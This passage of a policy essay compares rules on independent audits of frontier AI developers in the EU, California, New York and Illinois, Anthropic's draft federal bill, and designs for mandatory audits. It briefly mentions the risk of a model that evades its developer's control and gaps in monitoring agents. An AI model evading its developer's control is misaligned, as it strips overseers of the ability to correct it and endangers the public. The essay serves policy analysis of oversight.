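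| Rule | Is outside assessment mandatory? | Access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, though signatories promise it | Unspecified | None |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, with exceptions; signing is voluntary | "Appropriate" access to the model | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | No | None required | $1 million per violation |
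| New York | No | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers can use the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, which requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to use outside evaluators.

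Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if a company's documents leave its compliance in doubt or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can fine a company that refuses access. Of the authorities in the table, only the Commission could compel an outside evaluation by the end of 2026.

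California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

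### How the Illinois audit will work

Illinois' governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has published an adequate safety framework, followed it, and met the law's related disclosure duties. The act forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars any payment that depends on the result. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether, for example, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

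The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, but the company can insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and take no notes. The act mentions "materials" but does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run a model. Yet the auditor must judge whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power, which is difficult to do from documents alone.

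The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe and justify its redactions, as in California. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for more access, the company can still redact trade secrets, so these officials may know less about a problem than the auditor who found it.

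If the company has departed from its framework, the auditor must explain how and may recommend improvements. The act does not require the company to follow those recommendations or respond to them. The next year's auditor could look at the same problem, but a year is a long time to leave a flaw in monitoring unfixed. The act requires more of the company when an employee reports a danger anonymously through its internal channel. The company must then provide monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done.

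The attorney general can still sue a company that breaks its own framework, and an audit could supply the evidence. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for most of the leading developers.

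Other states may go further. Massachusetts senators have proposed independent evaluations every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the plan. Virginia has asked officials to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper (2026).

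### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would override state rules on independent audits, public risk disclosure and serious incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

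The draft would put a federal system in its place. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment couldn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

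Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked its terms on auditors' access to information, but objected that the government would not license the auditors. Registration alone would identify auditors without testing their competence. Without licensing, Bullock expects auditors to compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

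Wiblin focuses on the power to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, a suspension would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The draft also lists halting a model among the powers states would lose, though an apparent drafting error leaves that clause without effect. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June proposals. In those proposals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

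Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, explained the company's reasons for its draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that common national standards make sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents, and that some members of Congress will not support a bill unless it limits state regulation. The draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers, children and liability. It also added a power to halt models in internal use, which thezvi, a severe critic of the draft, considers a big improvement. Cimino promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators, and said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

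The political argument for a compromise was weaker than Cimino suggested, since Democrats were about to gain ground in Congress. Critics also had good reason to judge the text that Anthropic was circulating rather than its intentions. Even so, Anthropic changed its position considerably in six weeks. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that federal law set a minimum and let states be stricter. He also called for embedded evaluators and for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His proposal would meet Bullock's objection about licensing and let Illinois keep its audits. But it is an outline in an essay, and the effect of any bill based on it would depend on the wording.

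Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), so any federal audit law will probably need Republican votes.

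### Mandatory or voluntary audits

METR's four-company pilot allowed a company to leave quietly after reading its private report. A legal requirement to undergo audits prevents this. It also covers developers that would never volunteer, and careful companies no longer bear a burden that their rivals avoid. Amodei argues for legislation because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

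But an audit required by law can still be dishonest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues took a random group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

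Illinois has adopted the weaker design, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Judging a safety framework is far harder than measuring smoke, so a lenient auditor of an AI developer would be harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Random assignment of auditors and repeat checks of their work would be natural additions.

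Box-ticking is a serious risk when the law tests a company against its own promises. A developer that promises to monitor every agent may fail because of a nine-day gap in coverage, when it can pass every year by promising only to "consider appropriate monitoring". The Illinois law could therefore encourage vague frameworks. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by writing a few specific duties into the law, such as keeping a log of every alert that staff close without action.

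Mandatory audits may also change what employees write down. If the attorney general may read the audit report, an engineer has a reason to raise a doubt by phone instead of in a ticket, and the company has a reason to route incident reviews through its lawyers. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers from public records requests, but the state can still use them against the company. In the United States, people who sue for damages after a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence. A similar rule for AI audits would make it less risky to be candid, but it would also make it harder for victims to prove their case.

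Voluntary arrangements can be more flexible and go deeper than audits required by law. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead through internal tools that the Illinois law does not mention. Bullock warns that even the access terms in Anthropic's draft have problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. A law compelling access like an employee's could therefore be challenged in court. It would be sensible for the law to require a basic yearly audit, a written reply and a retest, while leaving companies free to admit assessors on broader terms.

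The shortage of auditors limits how fast any of this can happen. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, so three such investigations a year, as the Massachusetts timetable might require, would take 33 weeks per developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposals for regulation for describing the limits on state law in much more detail than the institutions that would do the assessing. Illinois has allowed some time to prepare, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. This would also give new auditors practice before anyone relies on their reports.
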